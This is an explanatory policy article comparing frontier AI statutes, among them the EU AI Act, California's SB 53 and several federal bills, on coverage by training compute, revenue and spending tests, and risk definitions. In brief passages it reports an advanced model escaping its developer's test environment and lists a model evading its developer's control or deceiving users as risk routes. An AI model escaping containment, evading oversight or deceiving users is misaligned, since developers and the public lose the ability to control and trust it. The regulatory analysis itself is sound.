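# How to design a statute for frontier AI: coverage, testing, cybersecurity and reasons for restrictions

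## What a frontier AI statute does, and the two models in force

A frontier AI statute places duties on the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of work, such as writing software, answering questions about chemistry or carrying out a long task on a computer. US texts call it a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The European Union uses the term "general-purpose model with systemic risk" and sets the threshold at 10^25.

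Two frontier AI laws are in force. The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. The US Congress has enacted nothing comparable, though its members published or introduced several proposals in the second half of 2026.

### Why legislators write a separate law

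Most technology regulation applies to particular uses. A bank, for example, answers for its credit scoring, and a hospital for its diagnostic software. This approach fits frontier models badly because one model may underlie thousands of products, and some of the worst harms need no product at all. Before the developer has sold anything, a thief could copy the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that let anyone who has them run the model. A model can also do damage while its developer is still testing it. In July 2026, days after an advanced model broke out of its developer's test environment, Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, gave this risk as a reason to legislate. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), a press release from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office for one of the federal bills, includes her statement.

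New AI capabilities have also led governments that did not want to regulate to consider it. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the Trump administration as consistently deregulatory until April 2026. Anthropic then gave only restricted access to its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. The White House briefly considered government review of models before release, but in June settled for a voluntary scheme.

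The main argument against such a law is that it would slow developers down while the United States is competing with China. Sponsors respond by limiting which companies it covers. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, defended the same federal bill on the ground that it reaches only a handful of companies and leaves startups alone. The CSIS comparison suggests another objection. It finds that the most burdensome state bills failed and that those that passed mirror what the industry already does, so a law may add little. The best answer is probably that a legal duty is harder for a company to drop than a voluntary practice when a competitor gets ahead. Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, was blunter when she said "No industry gets to police itself" in the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*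 (2026).

Anyone drafting a frontier AI statute has to decide which developers it covers, what those developers must do, who checks that they have done it, and when the government may restrict a model.

Drafters agree most on what developers must do. CSIS compared nine frameworks: six US state bills, the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, a set of company pledges made in Seoul in 2024, and a proposal by Anthropic. All nine have the developer write a safety framework (its own rules for finding and reducing severe risks), publish at least a redacted version, assess the risks of its models and take steps to reduce them. This agreement is slightly less impressive because two of the nine came largely from industry, and legislators wrote the others with industry's participation. The nine differ on coverage and outside checking.

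### The European Union: duties under a supervisor

The AI Act is a long regulation, and most of it concerns AI systems in particular uses, such as hiring. Its fifth chapter deals with general-purpose models. Articles 51 to 55 hold the main rules:

- Article 51 sorts the models. A model has systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a model itself.
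- Article 52 obliges the provider, the Act's word for the developer, to notify the Commission within two weeks. The provider may argue that its model is an exception.
- Article 53 applies to general-purpose models at large, with some relief for open-source ones. It requires technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data.
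- Article 54 makes providers from outside the EU appoint a representative inside it.
- Article 55 carries the heavier duties, and only for models with systemic risk. Providers must test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

Article 55 is short and doesn't specify how much testing is enough. The Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, provides more detail. Signing is voluntary. A provider that signs and follows the Code can cite it as evidence of compliance, while one that doesn't sign must demonstrate compliance some other way.

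The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, checks compliance. For the first year it could not enforce the duties it oversaw. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, impose fines and, as a last resort, require a provider to restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

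In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of amendments to EU digital laws, the "digital omnibus". The main change to the AI Act would postpone the rules on high-risk systems, which cover hiring and similar uses. The proposal did not change the duties in Articles 51 to 55 or the August 2026 start of enforcement.

### California: publication and reporting

SB 53 is State Senator Scott Wiener's second attempt at a frontier AI statute. The first, SB 1047, would have placed duties on developers, companies that rent out computing power, and auditors, and would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and commissioned an expert report, which came out in June 2025 and recommended transparency above all. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025.

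The resulting law is much lighter. A large frontier developer, meaning one above a revenue threshold, must write, publish and follow a safety framework. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model. It must also tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger. The theft of model weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. The law protects employees who raise concerns, and the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

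Under California's SB 53, no state official approves a model before release or has the power to order one off the market. Outside evaluation is also optional. According to CSIS, legislators added a requirement for third-party evaluation to the bill in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote, so a developer only has to disclose whether it used an outside evaluator.

The two laws share much of their vocabulary but differ in who decides what is safe enough. The AI Office can conclude that a provider has not reduced a risk sufficiently. California's attorney general has to show something like a missing document, a false statement, an unreported incident, or a framework that the developer wrote and then ignored. California's approach costs little to run and is hard to abuse, but it gives developers some reason to write their frameworks vaguely, because a vague commitment is difficult to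 break.

### Systemic risk and catastrophic risk

Each law defines the harm it is meant to prevent. The definition determines what a developer has to look for and, in some of the federal bills, when the government may act.

The California numbers below are in the state code, which Counsel Stack reproduces. A New York bill on the State Senate's website and the federal FRONTIER Act of July 2026 both open their definitions with the same words as the California code.

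| | Systemic risk (EU AI Act and Code) | Catastrophic risk (California SB 53) |
|---|---|---|
| Size of harm | A significant impact on the EU market; no figure | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, from a single incident |
| Likelihood | Actual or reasonably foreseeable effects | A "foreseeable and material" risk |
| What is at stake | Public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, society as a whole | Life, bodily safety, property |
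| Routes to harm | None listed in the Act. The Code names four and leaves the list open: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattack; harmful manipulation | Three, and no others: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft by the model without meaningful human oversight; the model evading its developer's or user's control |
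| Outside the definition | Risks that are not specific to the most capable models | Information publicly available elsewhere; lawful federal activity; harm to which the model did not materially contribute |

The American definition excludes mass manipulation of voters, violations of rights and damage to the environment, all of which CSIS places within the European approach. A disaster that kills 40 people falls below its numerical threshold for severity. The definition sets no number for likelihood, so a "foreseeable and material" risk could mean one chance in a hundred or one in a million, and the developer makes the first judgement.

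Two narrower gaps have already led federal drafters to change the wording. One comes from the phrase "single incident". Suppose copies of a model, running unsupervised, steal $2 million from each of 600 companies. The total is $1.2 billion, but a developer could argue that these were 600 incidents, each far too small to count. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison of the first federal draft with the state laws, points out that the June 2026 draft dropped the phrase. The sponsors put it back in July.

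The other gap concerns hacking. SB 53 covers a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, and it covers help to a human attacker only for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It therefore seems not to cover a criminal who directs a model step by step through an attack on a power grid. Since Mythos, such a case is no longer far-fetched. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the July FRONTIER Act lists assistance with a "cyber weapon" alongside the other weapons, which closes the gap.

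Europe's definition has the opposite weakness. Almost any serious harm could fit it, so a provider cannot tell from the Act alone where its obligations stop, and the Code and the AI Office have to decide. But because the EU measures a model's capabilities against the most advanced models of the day, its category can change with the technology, whereas a threshold of 50 people is fixed until a legislature changes it. The broad definition would be tolerable in a law that only requires publication. The case for numbers and a closed list is much stronger when the definition triggers a power to halt a model, because the developer needs to know in advance what could lead to such an order and a court needs a standard to judge it by.

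### The other texts and where they stand

The remaining laws and bills mostly start from California's structure and add to it. As of early December 2026:

- New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act passed the legislature in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.
- Illinois SB 315 passed the legislature shortly before June 2026 and adds compulsory outside audits. It was awaiting the governor's signature when the Future of Privacy Forum wrote about it that month. In July Trahan's office listed it among the state statutes that a federal law would displace, which suggests that it had become law without proving it.
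- The Great American AI Act is a discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, Massachusetts Democrat. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported its release on 4 June. Nobody has formally introduced it, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).
- The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, grew out of that draft. Obernolte and Trahan introduced it on 23 July 2026 with four co-sponsors. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows its referral to two House committees the same day and no action since. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised version and promised the full text later, in a statement that Targeted News Service carried.
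- The SAFE AI Act comes from Jacobs, Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican. They published an outline on 19 November 2026 and a discussion draft about two weeks later. It would put government evaluators inside the companies.
- The MONITOR Act is a Senate bill by Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, who announced its introduction on 3 December 2026 in a release that Targeted News Service also carried. It would require government approval before a developer releases an advanced model.

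Michigan and Massachusetts have bills at earlier stages.

The federal proposals have become stricter within six months. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer, compares the three most recent: the revised FRONTIER Act, SAFE and MONITOR. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, whereas the June draft and the July bill both would have. The stricter terms may lose Republican support. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised FRONTIER Act, and Maloy is the only Republican behind any of the three. Any bill that has not passed when the next Congress begins on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

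## Coverage by training compute

A statute for the most capable models needs a coverage test that a developer can apply to its own model, preferably before the model exists. The AI Act, SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act all use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training.

The main advantage of using training compute is that it is known early, because a developer has to reserve chips and electricity long before a big training run starts. Recital 111 of the AI Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, says that a model's full capabilities may be better understood once it is on the market. By then it is too late to require tests before release.

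Measured capability has also risen with training compute. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public database of AI models, estimated language models' training compute from their benchmark scores alone and was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. That is too imprecise to settle whether a particular model exceeds a compute threshold. Epoch also left out the less efficient models to get this fit, so the relationship holds best among models of a similar generation.

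A compute threshold also has a political advantage. Large training runs are expensive, so a high enough threshold exempts universities and small companies without the statute having to define "small company".

### Estimating the number

The usual estimate for a language model is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters (another word for the model's weights) and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. The 6 comes from how training works. For each token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction. Working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much arithmetic, which gives 2 + 4. A model with 1 trillion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 operations. That is just over the American line and twelve times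 the European one.

The formula assumes that every parameter is used for every token. In a "mixture of experts", a common design for large models, only some of them are, and P should be the number used for each token. If a tenth of the trillion parameters are active, training on the same data takes 1.2 × 10^25 operations. That puts the model far below the American threshold and just above the European one, although its total size hasn't changed.

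A developer can also estimate training compute from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they run, each chip's top speed and the share of that speed the chips actually reach. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include a worked example with Nvidia H100 chips running at 50% of their top speed of 989 trillion operations a second. At that rate, 25,000 H100s would reach 10^26 operations in about 94 days.

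The Commission accepts either method if the provider believes its estimate is accurate to within 30%. The provider should make the estimate before the main training run and track the total afterwards, since later training may take the model above the threshold. The margin matters for models near the threshold, because a provider could estimate 8 × 10^24 operations in good faith, stay within the permitted error, and still have trained a model with 1.04 × 10^25. The definition of a frontier model in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) includes no margin or estimation method. It does count integer as well as floating-point operations, so a developer could not avoid coverage by switching from one to the other.

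### A presumption at 10^25 and a definition at 10^26

The European threshold is a presumption, which a provider can rebut by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The provider bears the burden of proof and can submit benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training isn't finished. It cannot rely on its safeguards because, in the Commission's view, a model with dangerous capabilities and good safeguards still poses systemic risk, and the safeguards count towards the separate duty to reduce that risk. The provider's duties continue while the Commission considers the argument.

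The American compute threshold is part of the definition of a frontier model. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, since rescinded, set it at 10^26 operations, and the state bills took the number from there. Any general-purpose model above the threshold is a frontier model, even if it is mediocre, while a dangerous model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations is not. This makes the American test easier to apply and leaves less to argue about, but coverage depends entirely on where the threshold is set.

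Public counts of the models above each line are less reliable than they appear. CSIS reported that, as of May 2026, Epoch was tracking three models above 10^26 (xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5) and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. A more detailed Epoch list, with nothing newer than mid-2025, has 33 models above 10^25, of which 23 have estimates below 10^26 and eight have no estimate. This list puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25, below the American line, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26, above it.

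Much of the confusion comes from developers not publishing their training compute. Anthropic's Mythos is not among the three models that CSIS names, but it could still be above 10^26. Outsiders often cannot tell who is a frontier developer, and a regulator relying on public estimates would do little better. The EU partly addresses this by requiring the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it current (European Commission, *Article 52*).

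### What counts towards the total

Training used to be mostly one long run over a large body of text. Developers now follow that run with fine-tuning on selected examples and with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to good results. They also have models write training material, called synthetic data, for themselves or other models. A statute that sets a compute threshold has to specify which of these stages count toward it.

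Under the EU's general rule, a provider counts all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, and the Commission's guidelines address the difficult cases. The American texts have one sentence each on the subject. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* paraphrases the state law as counting initial training together with later fine-tuning or modifications, and the FRONTIER Act has nearly the same wording.

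| Computation | EU guidelines | SB 53 and FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run | Counts | Counts |
| Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the same developer | Counts | Counts |
| Generating synthetic data | Counts, including samples the developer throws away, unless the data is public | No rule |
| Training another model whose weights go into this one | Counts | Counts when the developer builds on an earlier model; no rule on merging several |
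| Training a larger model that teaches this one (distillation) | Does not count | No rule |
| Training a reward model, which scores answers during reinforcement learning | Does not count | No rule |
| Safety tests and failed experiments | Does not count | No rule |
| Running the finished model for users | Does not count | No rule |

The gaps in the American rules could determine whether a model is covered. Suppose a developer spends 5 × 10^25 operations generating private training data and 8 × 10^25 on training with it. Under the European rules both count, for a total of 1.3 × 10^26. In California the developer could argue that generating the data was a separate project and that its model used only 8 × 10^25, which is below the state's threshold.

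The European rules are also weak on distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one and picks up much of its ability. Suppose training the larger model took 3 × 10^26 operations, generating its outputs took 2 × 10^24, and training the smaller model on them took 5 × 10^24. The smaller model's total is 7 × 10^24, below both thresholds. If one company made both models, the Commission might still treat the smaller one as a later stage of the larger one, because its guidelines define "model" broadly and include a provider's later development work in the same model's lifecycle. That argument wouldn't apply if a competitor made the smaller model.

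New York's legislators tried to address this in an earlier version of the RAISE Act, which covered distilled models that cost at least $5 million in compute. They probably added the provision because of DeepSeek-R1, a cheap and capable Chinese model released in January 2025. They later dropped it, and CSIS thinks this was because they realized that naming one technique would miss small, powerful models made in other ways. The provision might not even have covered R1. Epoch classifies R1 as a further-trained version of DeepSeek's own V3 model, and further training of this kind is not distillation in the usual sense.

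### Models that another company modifies

Many companies build on models that others trained, especially models with published weights. A statute has to specify when such a company itself becomes a developer.

The European Commission treats a company that modifies a model as the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the original model had systemic risk, so does the modified one, and the company takes on the heavier duties, including notification. The Commission chose a relative figure because changing a large model takes more compute than making the same change to a small one. It says in its *General FAQ* that modifiers will become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

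For the trillion-parameter model above, a third of the original training compute is 4 × 10^25 operations. A company could therefore use three times the EU's systemic-risk threshold to modify the model without becoming a provider. Oddly, if the company does not know the original compute and cannot estimate it, its limit is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24, which is twelve times lower.

A more serious problem is that compute is a poor measure of how much a modification changes the risk. Training a model to stop refusing dangerous requests takes very little compute. The Commission seems to reason that the original provider can foresee small modifications and should allow for them in its own risk assessment. That is sensible for a provider that controls access to its model, but a provider that has already published the weights can do nothing about a modification, even one it foresees.

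The American texts have no separate rule for modifiers, only the sentence about cumulative compute. Under the FRONTIER Act, the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning "or other substantial modification the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". It is unclear who "the developer" is. Take a startup that downloads a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations and fine-tunes it with 10^22:

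- If the original run counts towards the startup's total, the startup has trained a frontier model and is a frontier developer. So is every university group that does the same thing. In California they would all owe the state a transparency report and incident reports, because those duties apply at any revenue.
- If only the startup's own computation counts, it is nowhere near the line. But then two companies can cross the line together without either being covered. One trains a model with 9 × 10^25 and the other adds 2 × 10^25. The finished model has had 1.1 × 10^26 operations of training and no frontier developer.

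The narrower reading is probably right. California's SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power to train the model, which suggests that only the person's own computing counts. The sponsors of the federal FRONTIER Act have also promised that it reaches only a handful of companies. But the federal bill leaves out California's phrase about the person's own use, which makes the broader reading easier to defend under the bill than under SB 53.

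The federal bill defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a frontier model is *deployed*, such as releasing its weights or adding a feature, that calls for a new risk assessment. Releasing weights uses almost no training compute, so it makes little sense to include it in a sum of training compute. The definition is also circular, because it applies to models that are already frontier models, while the sum is supposed to determine whether a model is one. The bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days to set criteria for these modifications, which might fix the definition. It would be simpler to use a different term in the counting rule and to state whose compute counts.

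California's vetoed SB 1047 had a separate threshold for fine-tuning. In the version that the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed, fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations created a new covered model. That is close to a third of the American threshold of 10^26, so for a model just above that threshold, the result would have been much the same as under the later EU rule.

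### How a fixed line ages

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability out of less computation. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor g each year, an ability that takes C operations today will take C/g^t after t years. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) gives the best-known estimate, which is that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. Eight months corresponds to a g of about 2.8, and the range runs from 1.8 to 5.3. The table starts from an ability that takes 10^26 operations.

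| Yearly factor g | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Time to fall to 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 3.3 years |
| 3 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 2.1 years |
| 5 | 2 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^24 | 8 × 10^23 | 1.4 years |

Biden's order set the American threshold a little over three years ago. With g = 3, an ability that would have required 10^26 operations in October 2023 now requires less than 4 × 10^24, which is also below the European threshold. This calculation is rough, since the estimate covers language models up to 2023 and a single g will not fit every ability. But even at the slowest rate in the table, the compute required for the ability falls well below the American threshold within a year.

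At the same time, the largest training runs keep growing, so more models cross any fixed threshold. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) estimated that the largest runs grow by a factor of 4.6 a year. It projected around 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030 (range 61 to 528). The three models that CSIS reported in May 2026 are far fewer than this trend implies. Some of the shortfall must come from secrecy, but some may be real, because developers have put more of their computing power into experiments and into running models for users.

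Lack of hardware is not the reason. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI's computing power reached the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s in 2025, about 17 times its level two years earlier. At the Commission's 50% utilisation, that many chips could in principle perform 10^26 operations in about 33 hours. Most of them are used for other work, but performing that many operations no longer takes an extraordinary effort.

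Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time therefore depends on the statute's purpose. The EU's category is relative, so its threshold ought to rise as the frontier moves, because a fixed one would cover models that have fallen behind. The rebuttal procedure already reduces this problem somewhat, because the Commission accepts that the standard of "most advanced" will change, and the provider of a modest model has a stronger case each year. The American definition of catastrophic risk is absolute, so the threshold ought to fall if the compute needed to help cause a catastrophe falls. However, the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department raise the threshold but not lower it.

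A threshold that falls over time would eventually cover small companies and hobbyists, whom no agency could supervise in any detail. There is also a decent argument for watching only the largest training runs, because a dangerous ability will usually appear there first, giving everyone else some warning before it becomes cheap to obtain. The strength of that argument depends on somebody using that time, for instance to fix the software that the first such model could break into.

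Neither threshold has changed so far. The European Commission's *Article 51* page still gives 10^25 in its consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which includes the recent digital omnibus amendments. The Commission's research arm did publish six studies on classifying models in October 2025, and their subjects included training compute thresholds, according to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025).

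### SB 1047 and the case against compute thresholds

Governor Newsom made the best-known attack on compute thresholds when he vetoed California's SB 1047. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing to train. Besides imposing the shutdown requirement, a later text of the California Legislature's *SB 1047* would have let the attorney general sue developers and created a state Board of Frontier Models. In the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also asked whether to regulate by cost and computation at all, or by a system's actual risks.

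The point about small models is correct, but it is an odd reason for a veto, since the natural remedy for a law that misses some dangerous models is to add them. Newsom also worried about holding back innovation. The blogger thezvi argued in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the alternative amounts to letting companies develop dangerous systems unsafely and then restricting their uses, with no way to enforce the restrictions on users. Even without a compute threshold, the present EU and American laws would miss most of the specialised models Newsom had in mind, because they cover only general-purpose models, which excludes a system that only designs proteins.

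In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing fast. Small models were overtaking much larger ones from a year or two before, and developers could improve a model after training in ways that a count of training operations does not capture. She recommended adjusting thresholds as the field changes and combining them with other measures of risk.

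Much of this has held up. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reported that xAI pretrained Grok 4, released in 2025, on more data than any other model, yet testers did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Some people in the field suspected that xAI lacked its competitors' algorithmic improvements. Compute spent at run time, when a model reasons through a problem or works as an agent, has grown enormously since Hooker wrote, and neither law counts it. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for November 2026 reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while overall computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The same weights can be much more capable when given more compute to reason with, so the same amount of training compute may correspond to quite different levels of danger. The laws are less out of date on reinforcement learning, which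 developers use to teach models to reason, because both count the compute it uses.

The standard defence, also from 2024, is Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds*. It agrees that compute is a crude proxy and argues that it should serve only as a first filter. Compute is easy to measure, available before training and hard to fake, so regulators can use it to pick out the models that deserve a closer look. Tests of those models should then determine which safeguards they need. On this view, the threshold can be wrong about the risk of some models, provided it is right often enough that the regulator spends its time on the correct few dozen.

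Legislators have mostly accepted the defence of compute thresholds. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), an expert report that Newsom commissioned around the time of the veto, called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and advised lawmakers to provide for changing the metric as well as the number. Three months after its release, Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same 10^26 threshold he had criticised. This is less inconsistent than it sounds, because SB 53 mainly requires developers to publish and report information, and a badly placed threshold does less damage when the duties it triggers are light.

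The filter argument does not account for dangerous models below the compute threshold. Closer examination can clear a harmless model above the threshold, as the EU's rebuttal procedure allows, but nobody examines a model below it. With g at 3, dangerous models below the threshold become more likely every year. A statute with a compute threshold therefore needs a second way to cover such models, and SB 53 has none.

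## Coverage by company size and by official designation

A statute can reach dangerous models below a compute threshold by covering companies instead of models, or by letting officials designate particular models. American drafters use company size, but only together with the compute test. The EU uses designation.

### The argument for covering companies

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) makes a detailed case for regulating companies. Dean Ball wrote it with Ketan Ramakrishnan, a legal scholar, before joining the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy. They propose that a statute should apply to a company once it spends enough on AI research and development. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on it in the last calendar year or plans to this year. The statute would then deal with the company's risky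 activities as a whole.

Their main reason is that some risks do not come from any single model. A developer might fail to guard an algorithmic secret, which a foreign government could steal and use to build powerful models. A developer might also hire a saboteur, or quietly abolish an internal safeguard against such failures. Two models can also be dangerous together when neither is dangerous alone, such as a capable agent that knows nothing about biological weapons and a weaker model that knows about them. A law that covers only models above a threshold would miss these risks.

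A compute threshold would also miss strong small models from big developers. In 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, which beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics and was almost certainly trained with less than 10^26 operations. A spending test would have covered o1-mini because of OpenAI's budget.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also think that "model" is too hard to define to be the basis of a law. Developers fine-tune models, combine them and connect them to other software, so a law that requires a report on each new model has to define "new". A company-based law could require reports at regular intervals, plus another whenever the company makes a decision likely to increase capability substantially.

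Using dangerous abilities as the trigger for coverage would be difficult because researchers still disagree about how to measure them, and they may first appear halfway through training. Worse, it would give developers a good reason not to look for dangerous abilities, since finding one would bring the developer under the law.

Finance offers a precedent for regulating companies as a whole. US regulators supervise many banks as institutions because a failure in a bank's processes can suddenly make a safe product risky. A drug does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so they approve drugs one at a time. A widely used AI model is more like the bank's product, since attackers keep finding new ways to subvert it.

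### Uses, models or companies

People who would rather regulate uses of AI say that their approach leaves developers free to experiment. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply partly by citing HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill about AI in decisions such as hiring, lending and insurance. It would have required companies that use AI to write risk plans and impact assessments, and it defined "decision" so broadly that an employer might have had to write an assessment to advertise a job on social media. The example shows that a use-based law can be very burdensome, but not that every such law must be, and HB 1709 dealt with discrimination rather than catastrophic risks.

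Their argument about timing is better. If a model deceives its users, the tendency came from its training, and the users can neither reliably detect it nor repair it. Someone who steals a model also won't submit the impact assessment that a use-based rule might require. Still, use-based rules have one advantage over company-based rules, because they work no matter who trained the model. A rule that DNA suppliers must screen their orders, for instance, would hinder a bioterrorist whether a large company or a hobbyist trained the model they used.

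The choice between company-based and model-based rules is closer. A company-based law mostly replaces one set of hard definitions with another, because someone still has to decide what counts as a major new capability and which salaries and chips count as AI research. The sample wording covers work on models with abilities "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition", a phrase lawyers could dispute for years. But Ball and Ramakrishnan are probably right that the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their technology, so a legislature would have to revise a spending figure less often than a compute figure.

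They also answer the worry that a company would divide its spending among subsidiaries to stay below the threshold. Courts and regulators already look through such arrangements in banking and labour law, and with so few companies at the frontier, an attempt would be obvious. If dangerous abilities spread to cheap models, they argue that the frontier companies would still need watching, but they admit they have no very good answer for everyone else.

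Bommasani and colleagues had warned about this problem three weeks earlier, in their report for California. They distinguish four types of threshold, based on the developer (its headcount, for example), the resources used to make the model (including compute), the model's tested abilities, or its impact, such as the number of commercial users. They compare these by how early a developer can know the figure, how easy it is to measure, and whether outsiders can check it. Developers can know compute earliest, since test results come only after development and impact figures only after release, which is too late for a rule about how to train. But outsiders can check test results by rerunning the test, while checking compute may require monitoring the developer's computers.

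By default, they advise choosing the type that matches the law's purpose. For safety law, they find tested risk and observed impact promising but not yet practical. They advise against generic measures of company size. DeepSeek showed that a small company can make an influential model, and OpenAI and Anthropic may look small by headcount. A size test can also cover a very large company from another industry that is only experimenting with AI. A test based on AI spending largely avoids the last two problems, but it can still miss a small company with an influential model. California's legislature nevertheless chose revenue, a customary measure of company size, for SB 53.

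### The money tests

SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act are hybrids. They use training compute to determine whether a company is a frontier developer, and the company's finances to determine how heavy its duties are. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this design could be a sensible intermediate step. The federal figures here come from the July text, and Trahan's revised version may change them.

- **SB 53:** a frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.
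- **FRONTIER Act, large:** the developer and its affiliates had more than $50 million in gross revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development, both over the preceding 36 months.
- **FRONTIER Act, very large:** the same test, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending.

The $50 million is a three-year total, so it averages less than $17 million a year, about a thirtieth of California's figure. Under the bill, the totals are also recalculated on the first day of every month, so a fast-growing company moves up within weeks of crossing the thresholds, whereas in California it would wait until the following January.

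The spending test addresses a weakness in the bill's predecessor. The June draft, the Great American AI Act, used a revenue test alone, with the same $500 million threshold as California, according to a Roll Call article that ArcaMax reprinted. Under that test, a lab funded by investors rather than sales could have trained a model as powerful as anyone's without being subject to the heavier duties. Investors valued one such lab, Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded, at $32 billion in 2025, before it had released a product.

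The July bill closes only part of this gap. A lab with one modest product and very high costs now counts as large. But the U.S. House of Representatives' text requires both conditions, so a lab with no revenue never counts as large, however much it spends. Interest on its bank deposits might change that, because the bill does not define "gross revenues" and $2 billion at 4% earns $80 million a year. Interest income shouldn't determine whether a company must publish a safety framework.

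The double condition also helps companies with high revenue but relatively low AI spending. If a retailer with $200 billion in yearly revenue trained a frontier model and spent $900 million on AI over three years, California would treat it as a large frontier developer, while the federal bill would leave it in the lowest tier.

It is hard to see whom the revenue condition is meant to protect, since a company that can spend $1 billion in three years is not a struggling startup. The condition might spare a research institute funded by grants, but an explicit exemption for such institutes would do that more directly.

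Both texts combine the figures of affiliated companies, which is the usual way to stop a company from splitting its accounts to avoid coverage. California counts parents, subsidiaries and sister companies, whether the link is direct or indirect. The federal bill defines affiliates only by control through an intermediary. Read literally, this excludes subsidiaries that the parent owns directly, which are the most common kind. A court might well reject that reading, but adding the words "directly or" would remove the ambiguity.

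The federal bill's tiers also depend only partly on the company. A large developer's framework has to apply to each of its frontier models, but it can leave out smaller models, even if hundreds of them work together as a team of agents.

### Designation in the European Union

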